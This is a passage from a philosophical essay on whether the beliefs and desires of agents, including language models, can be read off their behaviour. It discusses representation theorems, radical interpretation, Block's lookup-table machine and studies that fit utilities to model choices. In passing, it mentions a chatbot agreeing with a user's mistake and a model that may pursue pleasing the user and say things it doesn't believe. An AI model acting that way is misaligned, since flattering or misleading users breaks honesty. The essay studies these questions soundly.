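The replacement works for any other act too, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. Anna thinks rain and sun equally likely on the original numbers, but on the replacement numbers she is fairly sure it will rain and cares four times as much about what happens to her on sunny days as on rainy ones. Savage's axiom about ranking outcomes allows this, because multiplying utilities by a positive number doesn't change their ranking within a state. He excluded it by also requiring the *size* of each outcome's utility to be the same in every state. The simple version of Ramsey's measurement needs the same assumption, because the holiday has to be worth as much to Anna if it rains tomorrow as if it doesn't.

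The assumption that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens is sometimes false. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Even if the man thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving, he might rather bet on her survival than on a fair coin, because money would mean little to him if she died. An observer who made the assumption would wrongly conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than to die.

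Anna's choices after new evidence don't distinguish between her two sets of numbers either. Suppose a forecast triples the odds of rain. Her odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 on the original numbers and from 4:1 to 12:1 on the replacement numbers. The replacement odds are still four times the original odds, and the utilities still offset that difference, so both sets imply the same choices.

In "Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief" (2000), the philosopher Lyle Zynda changed the decision rule instead. Suppose Anna's degree of belief is b = 9p + 1, where p is her old credence, so the new scale runs from 1 to 10. If she ranks acts by adding up (b − 1) × u instead of p × u, every total is nine times what it was. With b = 5.5 for both rain and sun, taking the umbrella scores 4.5 × 8 + 4.5 × 6 = 63 and leaving it scores 45, so she still takes it. But b is not a probability, because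 her degrees of belief in rain and in its absence add up to 11, while certainty is 10. So Savage's theorem alone can't establish that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

In this example, b seems to be just p in other units, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. But Anna's choices also remain the same on a scale that runs backwards, where d = 1 − p and she weights each utility by 1 − d, although most people would call d a degree of doubt. To say that p, b and d all measure one state of Anna's, we need some reason beyond the theorem to think she has such a state.

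Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in "Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory" (2011) that we can't use these theorems to define credences and utilities. Besides the non-uniqueness, they pointed out that real people violate the axioms, so the theorems strictly assign them no credences. Defining the numbers this way would also make "maximize expected utility" empty advice, because anyone whose preferences satisfied the axioms would be following it by definition. These objections are strong against using the theorems as definitions, but much weaker against using Ramsey's procedure to measure the credences of someone already known to have them.

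This point is disputed for language models. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes credences understood as real mental states, which help cause behaviour, from credences understood as formal constructs derived from preferences. If credences are constructs, Anna's two sets of numbers are equally good summaries of her choices. If credences are mental states, at most one set is correct, and her choices don't determine which.

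### Lewis's further constraints

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis imagined an investigator who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes, desires and means. Lewis proposed several principles that a good interpretation must satisfy. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour rational. Another, the principle of charity, is that the interpretation should attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires he ought to have. Lewis took these to be the ones we would have had if we had lived Karl's life, with his evidence and upbringing. The principle allows for mistakes that such a life would make reasonable.

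Charity helps with Anna. If her only evidence is a forecast that gives rain an even chance, a credence of 0.8 is unreasonable, and nothing in her history explains why sunny days should matter four times as much. In Aumann's case, charity supports utilities that vary with the state, because a man who loves his wife would naturally care less about money after her death. Charity therefore works better than assuming that utility is always constant, but only because the investigator now uses facts about a person's life as well as their choices.

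Even so, strange interpretations can satisfy both principles. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis contrasted a basic desire for a long life with a desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Combined with suitably odd beliefs, the second desire could lead to the same behaviour as the first. Lewis counted his presumption against unnatural contents as part of charity. This presumption counts against attributing the second desire, but it doesn't help choose between a credence of 0.5 and one of 0.8, since both are about rain.

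Charity is a better guide to a language model's beliefs than to its desires. We know what evidence the model received about Paris, or about the weather in a report it has just read, but we have little idea what we would want if our whole upbringing had consisted of predicting text and receiving scores for answers.

### Separating goals from planning

People often fail to do what would best get them what they want, so Lewis's rationality principle is a stronger assumption than it seems. An investigator who allows for these failures must infer an agent's competence as well as its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an investigator can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

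Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* R scores each action in each situation and represents the agent's desires. The *planner* p turns any reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, and includes all the agent's skill and bias. They assume that the investigator already knows the agent's complete policy, π, so further observation would add nothing. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the rewards are.

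Take a robot that carries dirty cups to the kitchen. The intended description is that it wants the cups in the kitchen and plans competently. At least four other pairs fit its policy perfectly:

- (p_π, 0): the robot wants nothing, and its planner outputs π whatever the rewards are.
- (p_g, R_π): each action the robot actually takes has reward 1 and every other action has reward 0, and a greedy planner picks the highest immediate reward. The robot wants only to do whatever it does.
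- (−p_g, −R_π): each action the robot takes has reward −1 and every other action has reward 0, and the planner picks the lowest immediate reward. It hates everything it does and always does what it hates most.
- (−p, −R): the robot wants the cups kept out of the kitchen, and plans expertly to get as little of what it wants as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. They show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't select the intended one. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given the simplest pair that fits, a short extra program can apply its planner to its reward function to get the policy, and another short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The fourth pair is about as simple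 as the intended one, since putting a minus sign in front of both parts takes very little code.

They also argue, without claiming a proof, that for humans the intended pair is considerably *more* complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of human bias would contain a lot of numerical detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The intended pair would have to specify the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree, with one another and with their earlier selves, about which choices are rational.

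This further claim looks doubtful for the robot. The shortest description of its policy may well be "find a route to the kitchen and take the cups there", in which case the intended pair is about as simple as any. The degenerate pairs then match its simplicity only by reusing its contents, since the shortest way to specify "whatever the robot does" is to describe the robot's goal and planner. The table that grouped the bucket's states had the same defect. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because the same two minus signs turn the intended pair into the reversed one and back.

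Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an investigator needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't provide them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. Lewis's principles are assumptions of this kind, and his rationality principle rules out the robot that always acts against its own goals. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder makes the same point about language models in an essay on whether they have beliefs. He writes that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalize any behaviour, so attributing beliefs and preferences is useful only relative to some standard of what a rational agent would believe.

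### What a capable agent's policy contains

An investigator who knows the agent's goal can infer much more from its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve many different goals, anyone who has its policy can use that policy to calculate how the agent's environment works.

Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that don't change over time. It receives goals as instructions, such as "reach the engineer and sound the alarm". Goals can be chained into sequences of up to n steps, or offered as alternatives. Richens and colleagues assume that for every such goal the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy would. The policy then determines an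 estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent choices between incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and we tell the agent to make one of two things happen: the door opens on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or it opens on more than k. A competent agent will pursue "more than k" when k is 20 and "at most k" when k is 95. It will switch when k is around 70, which reveals the probability. By the formula, if an agent performs perfectly on goals of up to 101 steps, its choices determine P to within about 0.065. If it succeeds only half as often as the best policy would, the error bound rises to about 0.092. Perfect performance on goals of up to 10,001 steps lowers the bound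 to about 0.0065.

Agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed one that acts optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so its policy contains no information about them. They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. The proof covers only fully observed environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction.

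The theorem avoids the earlier ambiguities by assuming that success has the same value in every state and that the goal is known. The first assumption prevents us from trading credence against utility, as we did for Anna, and the second means we don't have to separate the goal from the planning. But the theorem doesn't require the agent to satisfy Savage's axioms, which Richens and colleagues note current AI systems don't satisfy. They also note that Savage's approach might assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random, even though it has learned nothing about its surroundings. Their theorem doesn't have this consequence, because a random agent would fail to achieve most goals.

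The method recovers how the environment actually works, which may differ from what the agent *believes*. To recover beliefs, one can assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the world. The same calculation then yields that model, but only by assuming that the model exists. Both versions of the result concern information in the policy, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the result doesn't establish that the agent uses a world model to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't rule out any gerrymandered realizers.

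### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

A language model has no known goal apart from what its instructions say. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what models want by asking them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

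They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

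Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and found that as models grew, a lottery's utility came closer to the average utility of its prizes. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

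The good fit has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models on religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. It is less clear what the fit means, because the format forces a preference. When *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality, but forcing a choice again produced a hierarchy of countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends", and the share of questions about stated preferences on which they chose one of these ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

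Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Some models pick "A" on certain pairs whichever outcome comes first, and they treated this as an expression of indifference because averaging over both orders made the utilities predict other choices better. But indifference can't explain a ten-to-one exchange rate that vanishes when a neutral answer is available. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that only a forced choice brings out, or it may have a real one and have learned that stating it is unacceptable. The same puzzle arises with the chatbot that agrees with its user's mistake.

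Mazeika and colleagues tested whether rewording the questions changed the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version. Each model's utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options or put long software logs before it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task, having five models make the choices either plainly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes kept roughly the same overall order, but the rankings within a subject often changed, and the rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. These shifts were much larger than those from paraphrasing.

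Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such utilities are measurements made in a context, not fixed properties of a model. That seems right about the measured utilities, but a person with stable desires might also choose differently when writing a Reddit post and a school essay, because they expect different things to suit each. The model's desires could likewise stay the same while its beliefs about what the task requires change. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also suggests that a model has more than one preference ranking.

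Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes. If a model prefers a new medicine to a kayak, it should also prefer a more effective version of the medicine to the kayak. They built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. This gave 3,000 sequences of seven comparisons. A sequence passes if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. For GPT-5.4, 41.3% of sequences passed without step-by-step reasoning and 58.6% with it. For the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, the figures were 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small drop among seven versions counts as failure, but it exposes inconsistencies that a good overall fit can hide.

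All these experiments ask a model what it prefers, and people's answers to such questions often differ from what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore studies models' choices between real tasks. It also reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to get them to work harder, and found no reliable effect. If that holds up, it is strong evidence against calling the fitted numbers desires, since a desire is supposed to produce action.

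### Which ambiguities such data could remove

Choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal only the order of a model's utilities, not their sizes. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the sizes by assuming that models choose less consistently between outcomes of similar value. Their lotteries, which use stated probabilities as Ramsey used his coin, provide an independent check. The two methods agree better in larger models, which is some evidence that the sizes are more than a by-product of the fitting. Further lotteries could determine the sizes, at least for a model that believes the stated probabilities.

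Predicting unseen choices also rules out some empty attributions. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, while the fitted description has only 1,000 numbers, an average and a variance for each outcome. The hypothesis that a model wants nothing and just follows its policy can't predict the choice in a new pair without the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's investigator already has the policy. A real investigator doesn't, and is therefore entitled to prefer the hypothesis that makes successful predictions.

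However many choices we observe, we can adjust credences and utilities together and still fit them all, so we need a separate measure of credence. Keeling and Street describe three for language models. Researchers ask a model how confident it is, count how often it gives the same answer in repeated trials, or read off the probability it assigns to the word "True". If a model's stated credence in rain were one half, that would favour Anna's original numbers over the replacements. Keeling and Street doubt that any of these methods reliably tracks credences, partly because a model might imitate the reports of a well-calibrated person.

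Wilder describes a way to test whether a candidate for a model's belief plays a belief's role in action. Once we know the belief, the model's choices should contain no further information about the true state of the world. He reports that strong models come quite close to this in simple decision problems. The test could show that a model's stated confidence leaves out evidence the model acts on. But it can't distinguish a credence from any relabelling that preserves its information, so p, 9p + 1 and the credence obtained by quadrupling the odds of p all pass or fail together.

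*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models fifteen kinds of economic choice and estimates their preferences together with a rule for imperfect choosing. Under this rule, the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its utility, except that the model sometimes lapses and picks at random. If we reverse the sign of every utility and let the probability grow as utility falls, the predictions are exactly the same. The choices therefore fit equally well with a language model that, like the robot that thwarts its own wishes, tends to choose what it wants least. Researchers don't report the reversed utilities because they assume that agents tend to choose what they want.

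## Whether internal structure matters once behaviour is fixed

Suppose an investigator knew a system's output for every possible input and had found a set of beliefs and desires that explained those outputs well. Philosophers disagree about whether a discovery about the system's internal structure could still show that the attribution was wrong. The standard test case comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

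### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's machine has to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Since English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed, only finitely many conversations could take place in that time. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's contributions are sensible. To give the machine a definite personality, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

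This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever remark in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. The view excludes only some ways of producing sensible replies. Block was willing to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

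Block wrote about intelligence because he thought older arguments had already refuted behavioural definitions of belief and desire. Someone who wants ice cream will take a cone only if they know it is ice cream, so no single pattern of behaviour defines the desire. But that argument is weak against a view that attributes a whole set of beliefs and desires at once, so it is worth asking whether the machine has beliefs too.

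Suppose the judge mentions that it is raining and later asks what to take on a walk, whether the washing will dry and why the cat is wet. If Anna were answering, her belief that it was raining would help produce all three answers, and all three would change if she lost it. The machine has a separate stored sentence for each question at each point in each conversation, and a programmer could alter one without affecting the others. Its nearest thing to a belief that it is raining is a list of all the places in the table where Bertha would think so, which nothing in the machine groups together. This is an almost pure case of a gerrymandered realizer. It can still satisfy an automaton's rules because the machine's place in the table, like Chalmers's input memory, depends on everything the judge has typed.

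### Replies to Block

The most common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself cited an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's test uses 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reports a calculation based on the information capacity of space and time. It implies that a memorizing machine could pass a Turing test lasting no more than a few seconds.

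Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition must hold in every possible case. That is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence or belief by behaviour, but not to someone who treats behaviour as evidence, who only needs it to be true that nothing we will ever meet converses by using such a table. If Shieber is right, even a short sensible conversation rules out this particular gerrymandered realizer.

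A defender of the definition could add that an intelligent system must avoid explosive growth in the resources it needs. Block pointed out that this is a condition on what happens inside the system, so adding it concedes his main claim. He also described a machine that might meet the condition. It imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and it solves the same equations however long the conversation lasts. Block thought this machine was unintelligent too, but here his verdict is much less convincing. The calculation would contain a counterpart of every state of the person's brain, and these counterparts would depend on one another as the brain states do. A functionalist therefore has good reason to say that the simulation has the person's beliefs.

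Another objection is that the table reveals little about real systems. A language model with billions of weights can't store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider the charge that language models merely memorize, and cite a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Every game opens with one of four moves. Researchers left the quarter of games that began with one of these out of the training data, and the model did equally well on them. A table of the training games would contain no entries for those games. But Block also described a hybrid that combines a small table with tricks like the keyword rules in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 imitation of a psychiatrist. The hybrid is closer to what critics of language models have in mind. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that some researchers explain the Othello model's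 moves by thousands of narrow rules. For a real network, then, we need to know how much of its behaviour comes from states that affect many answers, and how much from rules that each affect a few.

Some philosophers and computer scientists accept that the lookup table might have mental states. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rules out tables made by conscious beings who act out a response to every input, and asks us to allow that a computer program might model the human mind. Automatic software optimization could then turn that program into a table by computing its answers in advance. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would have granted the program.

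This argument has some force, because it is hard to say at which step of the conversion the beliefs would disappear. But small changes can add up to a large one. The finished table lacks the original program's states that each affected many answers. If a belief has to be such a state, the program's beliefs helped produce the table but play no part when someone uses it.

### The case that behaviour is enough

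Interpretationists can accept that the table has beliefs without considering how it was made. Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of the view, imagined Martians who could predict everything on Earth from physics alone. They could foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered shares in General Motors. But unless they thought of him as wanting to buy shares, they would miss that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

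In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett held that a pattern really exists in some data if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item. For example, a picture might consist of 900 dots in alternating black and white blocks, with 1% of the dots misprinted. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but giving the positions of the nine errors takes only about 90, plus a few more to describe the blocks. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns like this in what people do. They are imperfect, because people sometimes act irrationally, but they make behaviour far easier to describe and predict.

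Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply the view to language models. As they state it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Roughly, the hypothesis must be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predict accurately enough in a wide enough range of counterfactual circumstances. Saying that a falling apple wants to reach the ground is no simpler than citing gravity, and it predicts less accurately. An account of someone's cell biology might predict that they will buy a cup of coffee, but it would be far more complicated than saying that they want one.

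Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, a turning point in the French Revolution. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. This is a problem for the view that language models only pass on the meanings of human writing, as photocopiers and libraries do, because presumably nobody had ever called Robespierre by that name. If the model *intends* "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, that would explain the text and predict its answers to further questions about Starlight.

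They conclude that anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should become more confident that language models have beliefs. They also say that much more work would be needed to establish how reliably models do such things. That reliability matters a great deal by their own definition, since one striking answer doesn't show that the hypothesis predicts well in a wide range of circumstances.

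Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend what they call objective interpretationism in "What Does ChatGPT Want?". On this view, a system has beliefs if the best theory of its behaviour uses them, whether or not anyone has thought of that theory or has any use for it.

All of these versions exclude gerrymandered attributions because they explain poorly, not because their realizers are unnatural. If we say that Armstrong and Mindermann's robot wants to do exactly what it does, we need a complete record of its actions to say what it wants, so the attribution is no shorter than the record and predicts nothing. Lewis's desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday adds a complication without improving the predictions. A rock's supposed beliefs add nothing to a physical description of the rock. It is harder to exclude the interpretation that the robot plans expertly to get as little as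 possible of what it wants, because this is about as simple as the intended interpretation. To exclude it, interpretationists assume that the system is rational, much as Lewis relied on charity. If two interpretations are still equally good, Dennett accepts that no deeper fact decides between them.

By this standard, Block's machine has beliefs. The explanation "It looks up its replies" doesn't help us predict anything unless we also have the table, while "It thinks it's raining and hates getting wet" is just as short and lets us predict a great deal. Interpretationists can reasonably call this result tolerable, since it only concerns a machine that can't exist.

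Two other difficulties seem more serious. The first is that simplicity depends on vocabulary. If English had a single common word for the Monday desire, that desire would be simple to attribute. Interpretationists therefore have to say that some contents are more natural than others, even if they don't care whether realizers are natural.

The other difficulty, probably the weakest point in the view, is deciding which counterfactual circumstances count. If only new inputs count, the theory that the machine thinks like Bertha fits perfectly. It fits less well if changes to the machine's insides count too. If Anna changed her mind about whether the washing would dry, her answers to related questions would normally change as well, but when a programmer changes the machine's stored reply about the washing, all its other replies stay the same. An interpretationist who counts such cases has admitted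 that internal structure matters, and one who excludes them needs a reason.

### The case that internals matter

Representationalists have to say which internal states qualify as beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on internal representations. Two come from Jerry Fodor, who required that representations help to cause a system's behaviour, and that they do so in ways that match ordinary reasoning. For example, a representation that it is raining should combine with a representation that rain soaks washing, and lead the system to expect wet washing. Block's machine meets the first requirement, since its place in the table leads to its next reply, but it fails the second because its stored sentences never combine.

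The remaining conditions are that the states carry information about the world, that relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent, and that some process of selection produced them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five. As evidence of mirroring, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, given examples matching names of reddish colours to numerical colour codes, could then match names and codes for blues. They also note that different networks of physical properties can share one structure. Mirroring alone therefore can't determine what a state represents, much as Newman argued against Russell.

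Belief and desire require stable dispositions to act as well as representations of the world, and Goldstein and Levinstein assess the two requirements separately. This is sensible, because a weather map represents rain without believing or wanting anything. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models represent the world is quite strong, but they regard whether the models have stable dispositions to act as an open question.

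Some of the evidence about action comes from economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. A GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous proposals after it had played the responder. Coding agents provide better evidence because they divide a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. But users specify the agents' goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein observe that each session starts without memories of earlier ones. Training may also have produced tendencies that depend on the prompt and don't form a coherent set of desires.

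Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. One possible response is that each conversation creates a separate agent. An agent asked to play chess would want to win and have no interest in poetry, even if another conversation with the same model is entirely about poetry. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the different answers. The model would then often say things it doesn't believe. Separating beliefs from speech in this way protects the claim that the model has beliefs, but makes that claim harder to test by talking to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to have an easier time here, since researchers can observe everything inside a model.

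Standing beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, raise a further difficulty. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people have a belief only if they are obliged to revise it when they meet strong counter-evidence, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so whatever they store can't change in response to new evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model's activations do change in response to evidence during a conversation. This answer covers beliefs that are active at a given moment, but on Helton's premises a model might still have no standing beliefs.

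Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four criteria for recognising a belief inside a language model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the more ambitious goal of explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting that something is the case. Finding the concepts in a network isn't enough, because activity for "kill" and "humans" could be part of representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, aim to cause one or merely be supposing one.

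Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a *thought log*, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. To derive these entries from weights and activations, researchers need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Most theories appeal to *information* (what the state normally occurs with) or *use* (what the state leads the system to do). Chalmers finds that present methods apply mainly to belief-like states and don't obviously extend to goals. This limitation matters because Goldstein and Levinstein's open question about action depends most on goals.

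He avoids the debate about whether AI systems have minds by allowing *generalized* attitudes. A thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of 70, whether or not it has a mind. This lets the research proceed, but the standard is so low that finding a generalized attitude in a network wouldn't establish that the network believes anything.

### Whether networks have separate beliefs

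William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (1990) that looking inside a network may reveal nothing that deserves to be called a belief. (This is not the Ramsey of the Ramsey sentence.) They held that common sense treats beliefs as separate items. A person can gain or lose one belief while keeping nearly all the others, and one belief can influence an action while another plays no part in it.

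In their example, Inspector Clouseau believes that a village hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train isn't running. A butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the morning train. Either belief would be enough for Clouseau to conclude that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, he may have used only one of them, and there would be a fact about which one he used.

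Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, 4 intermediate units and one output unit to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more. The weights in the two networks differed throughout, and no part of the second corresponded to the extra sentence. Since each network stored its sentences together across its weights, they argued that it made no sense to ask which stored sentence had caused a particular output. They added that the networks storing "Dogs have fur" had nothing useful in common at the level of units and weights, and formed a "chaotically disjunctive set". They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as common sense understands them.

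The philosopher Andy Clark replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had described their networks at the wrong level. Statistical analysis can sort the intermediate activations into meaningful groups, and two networks with quite different weights may have similar groups. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated an appeal to activations. They objected that activations last only while the network is working, but people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them. A lasting belief could instead be a disposition to produce a certain pattern of activation, but they doubted that such dispositions were separate enough to act independently of one another.

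Chalmers thinks that a system can have propositional attitudes even if it isn't designed around them. He may be right that common sense has no theory about how brains store beliefs. But people often want to know which of several possible reasons someone acted on, and the Clouseau example seems to capture this.

Beliefs may also be more separate in some networks than in others, and a network with four intermediate units is a poor guide to a modern language model. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues adjusted one middle part of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so one change had several appropriate effects. But Chalmers, citing work by other researchers, adds that such changes seem fragile, because the altered model doesn't complete the words "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".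 The adjustment seems to have changed something less general than a belief but more general than an entry in a table.

### Less demanding kinds of belief

In other work, Chalmers uses the term *quasi-belief* for what behaviour alone can establish. A system quasi-believes that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. Block's machine has quasi-beliefs by this definition, whether or not it has real beliefs. The term lets people who disagree about minds agree on how to describe a chatbot. But the behaviour can still be ambiguous. The chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake can be interpreted as quasi-believing the claim or as quasi-wanting to please.

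In *Deflating Deflationism*, Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling and colleagues examine two arguments that language models have no mental states, and find neither decisive. Some critics point out that a model's apparently intelligent behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar cases, and others attribute the behaviour to a different cause, such as training to predict text. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues argue that people's ordinary habit of attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models provides some justification for doing so, as long as we understand these states without demanding metaphysical assumptions. They recommend more caution about consciousness.

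The justification they describe is defeasible, meaning that further evidence could overturn it. Discovering that a chatbot worked like Block's machine might well do so, which makes their position more open to internal evidence than strict interpretationism is. Their position also leaves open which internal discoveries would be enough to overturn the justification.

### The model or the character

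Block's programmers gave their machine the personality of one aunt. A language model can reply as an aunt, a pirate or a doctor, depending on the prompt, so it is unclear who would have the beliefs. If someone asks a model to play a doctor from 1750, the character may say that bleeding cures fevers, while something in the model still distinguishes this from what modern medicine accepts.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss both the model and the chatbot built from it, but suggest that questions about representation are mainly about the model and questions about action are mainly about the chatbot. Their proposal that each conversation creates a separate agent makes the believer closer to the character than to the model. An interpretationist should choose whichever subject best explains the behaviour, and may need more than one. A representationalist can also look for states that stay the same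 when the character changes, which would be a reason to attribute those states to the model.

### Which premises each side rejects

The first premise of the central argument is that believing means having states that fill a certain role. Interpretationists accept this only if a pattern in the behaviour of the whole system can count as such a state. They disagree mainly with the fourth premise, that behaviour doesn't select one assignment of beliefs and desires among those that fit. They hold that it usually does when we apply the normal standards of good explanation, and that these standards aren't further facts about what is inside the system. If two assignments remain tied, they deny there is anything more to discover.

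Ramsey, Stich and Garon would reject the third premise for networks like theirs. The argument assumes that many internal assignments fit the role of a belief, but none fits if that role requires a belief to be separate from other beliefs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues make the first premise less demanding, so that ordinary practice can justify an attribution before anyone has identified a realizer. Chalmers can attribute quasi-beliefs without rejecting any premise, because the argument is about beliefs.

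Representationalists can accept all four premises and conclude that something inside the system must determine which assignment is correct. Block's machine illustrates why they think so, but it is physically impossible. To show that the problem arises in practice, they need real networks that behave alike but differ internally in ways that matter for belief.

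## Trained networks that behave alike and differ inside

Small neural networks often learn to reach the same answers in different ways. Whether this helps representationalists depends on how the networks differ, because two networks can differ in every weight and still have the same beliefs, if they have any.

### Differences that don't matter

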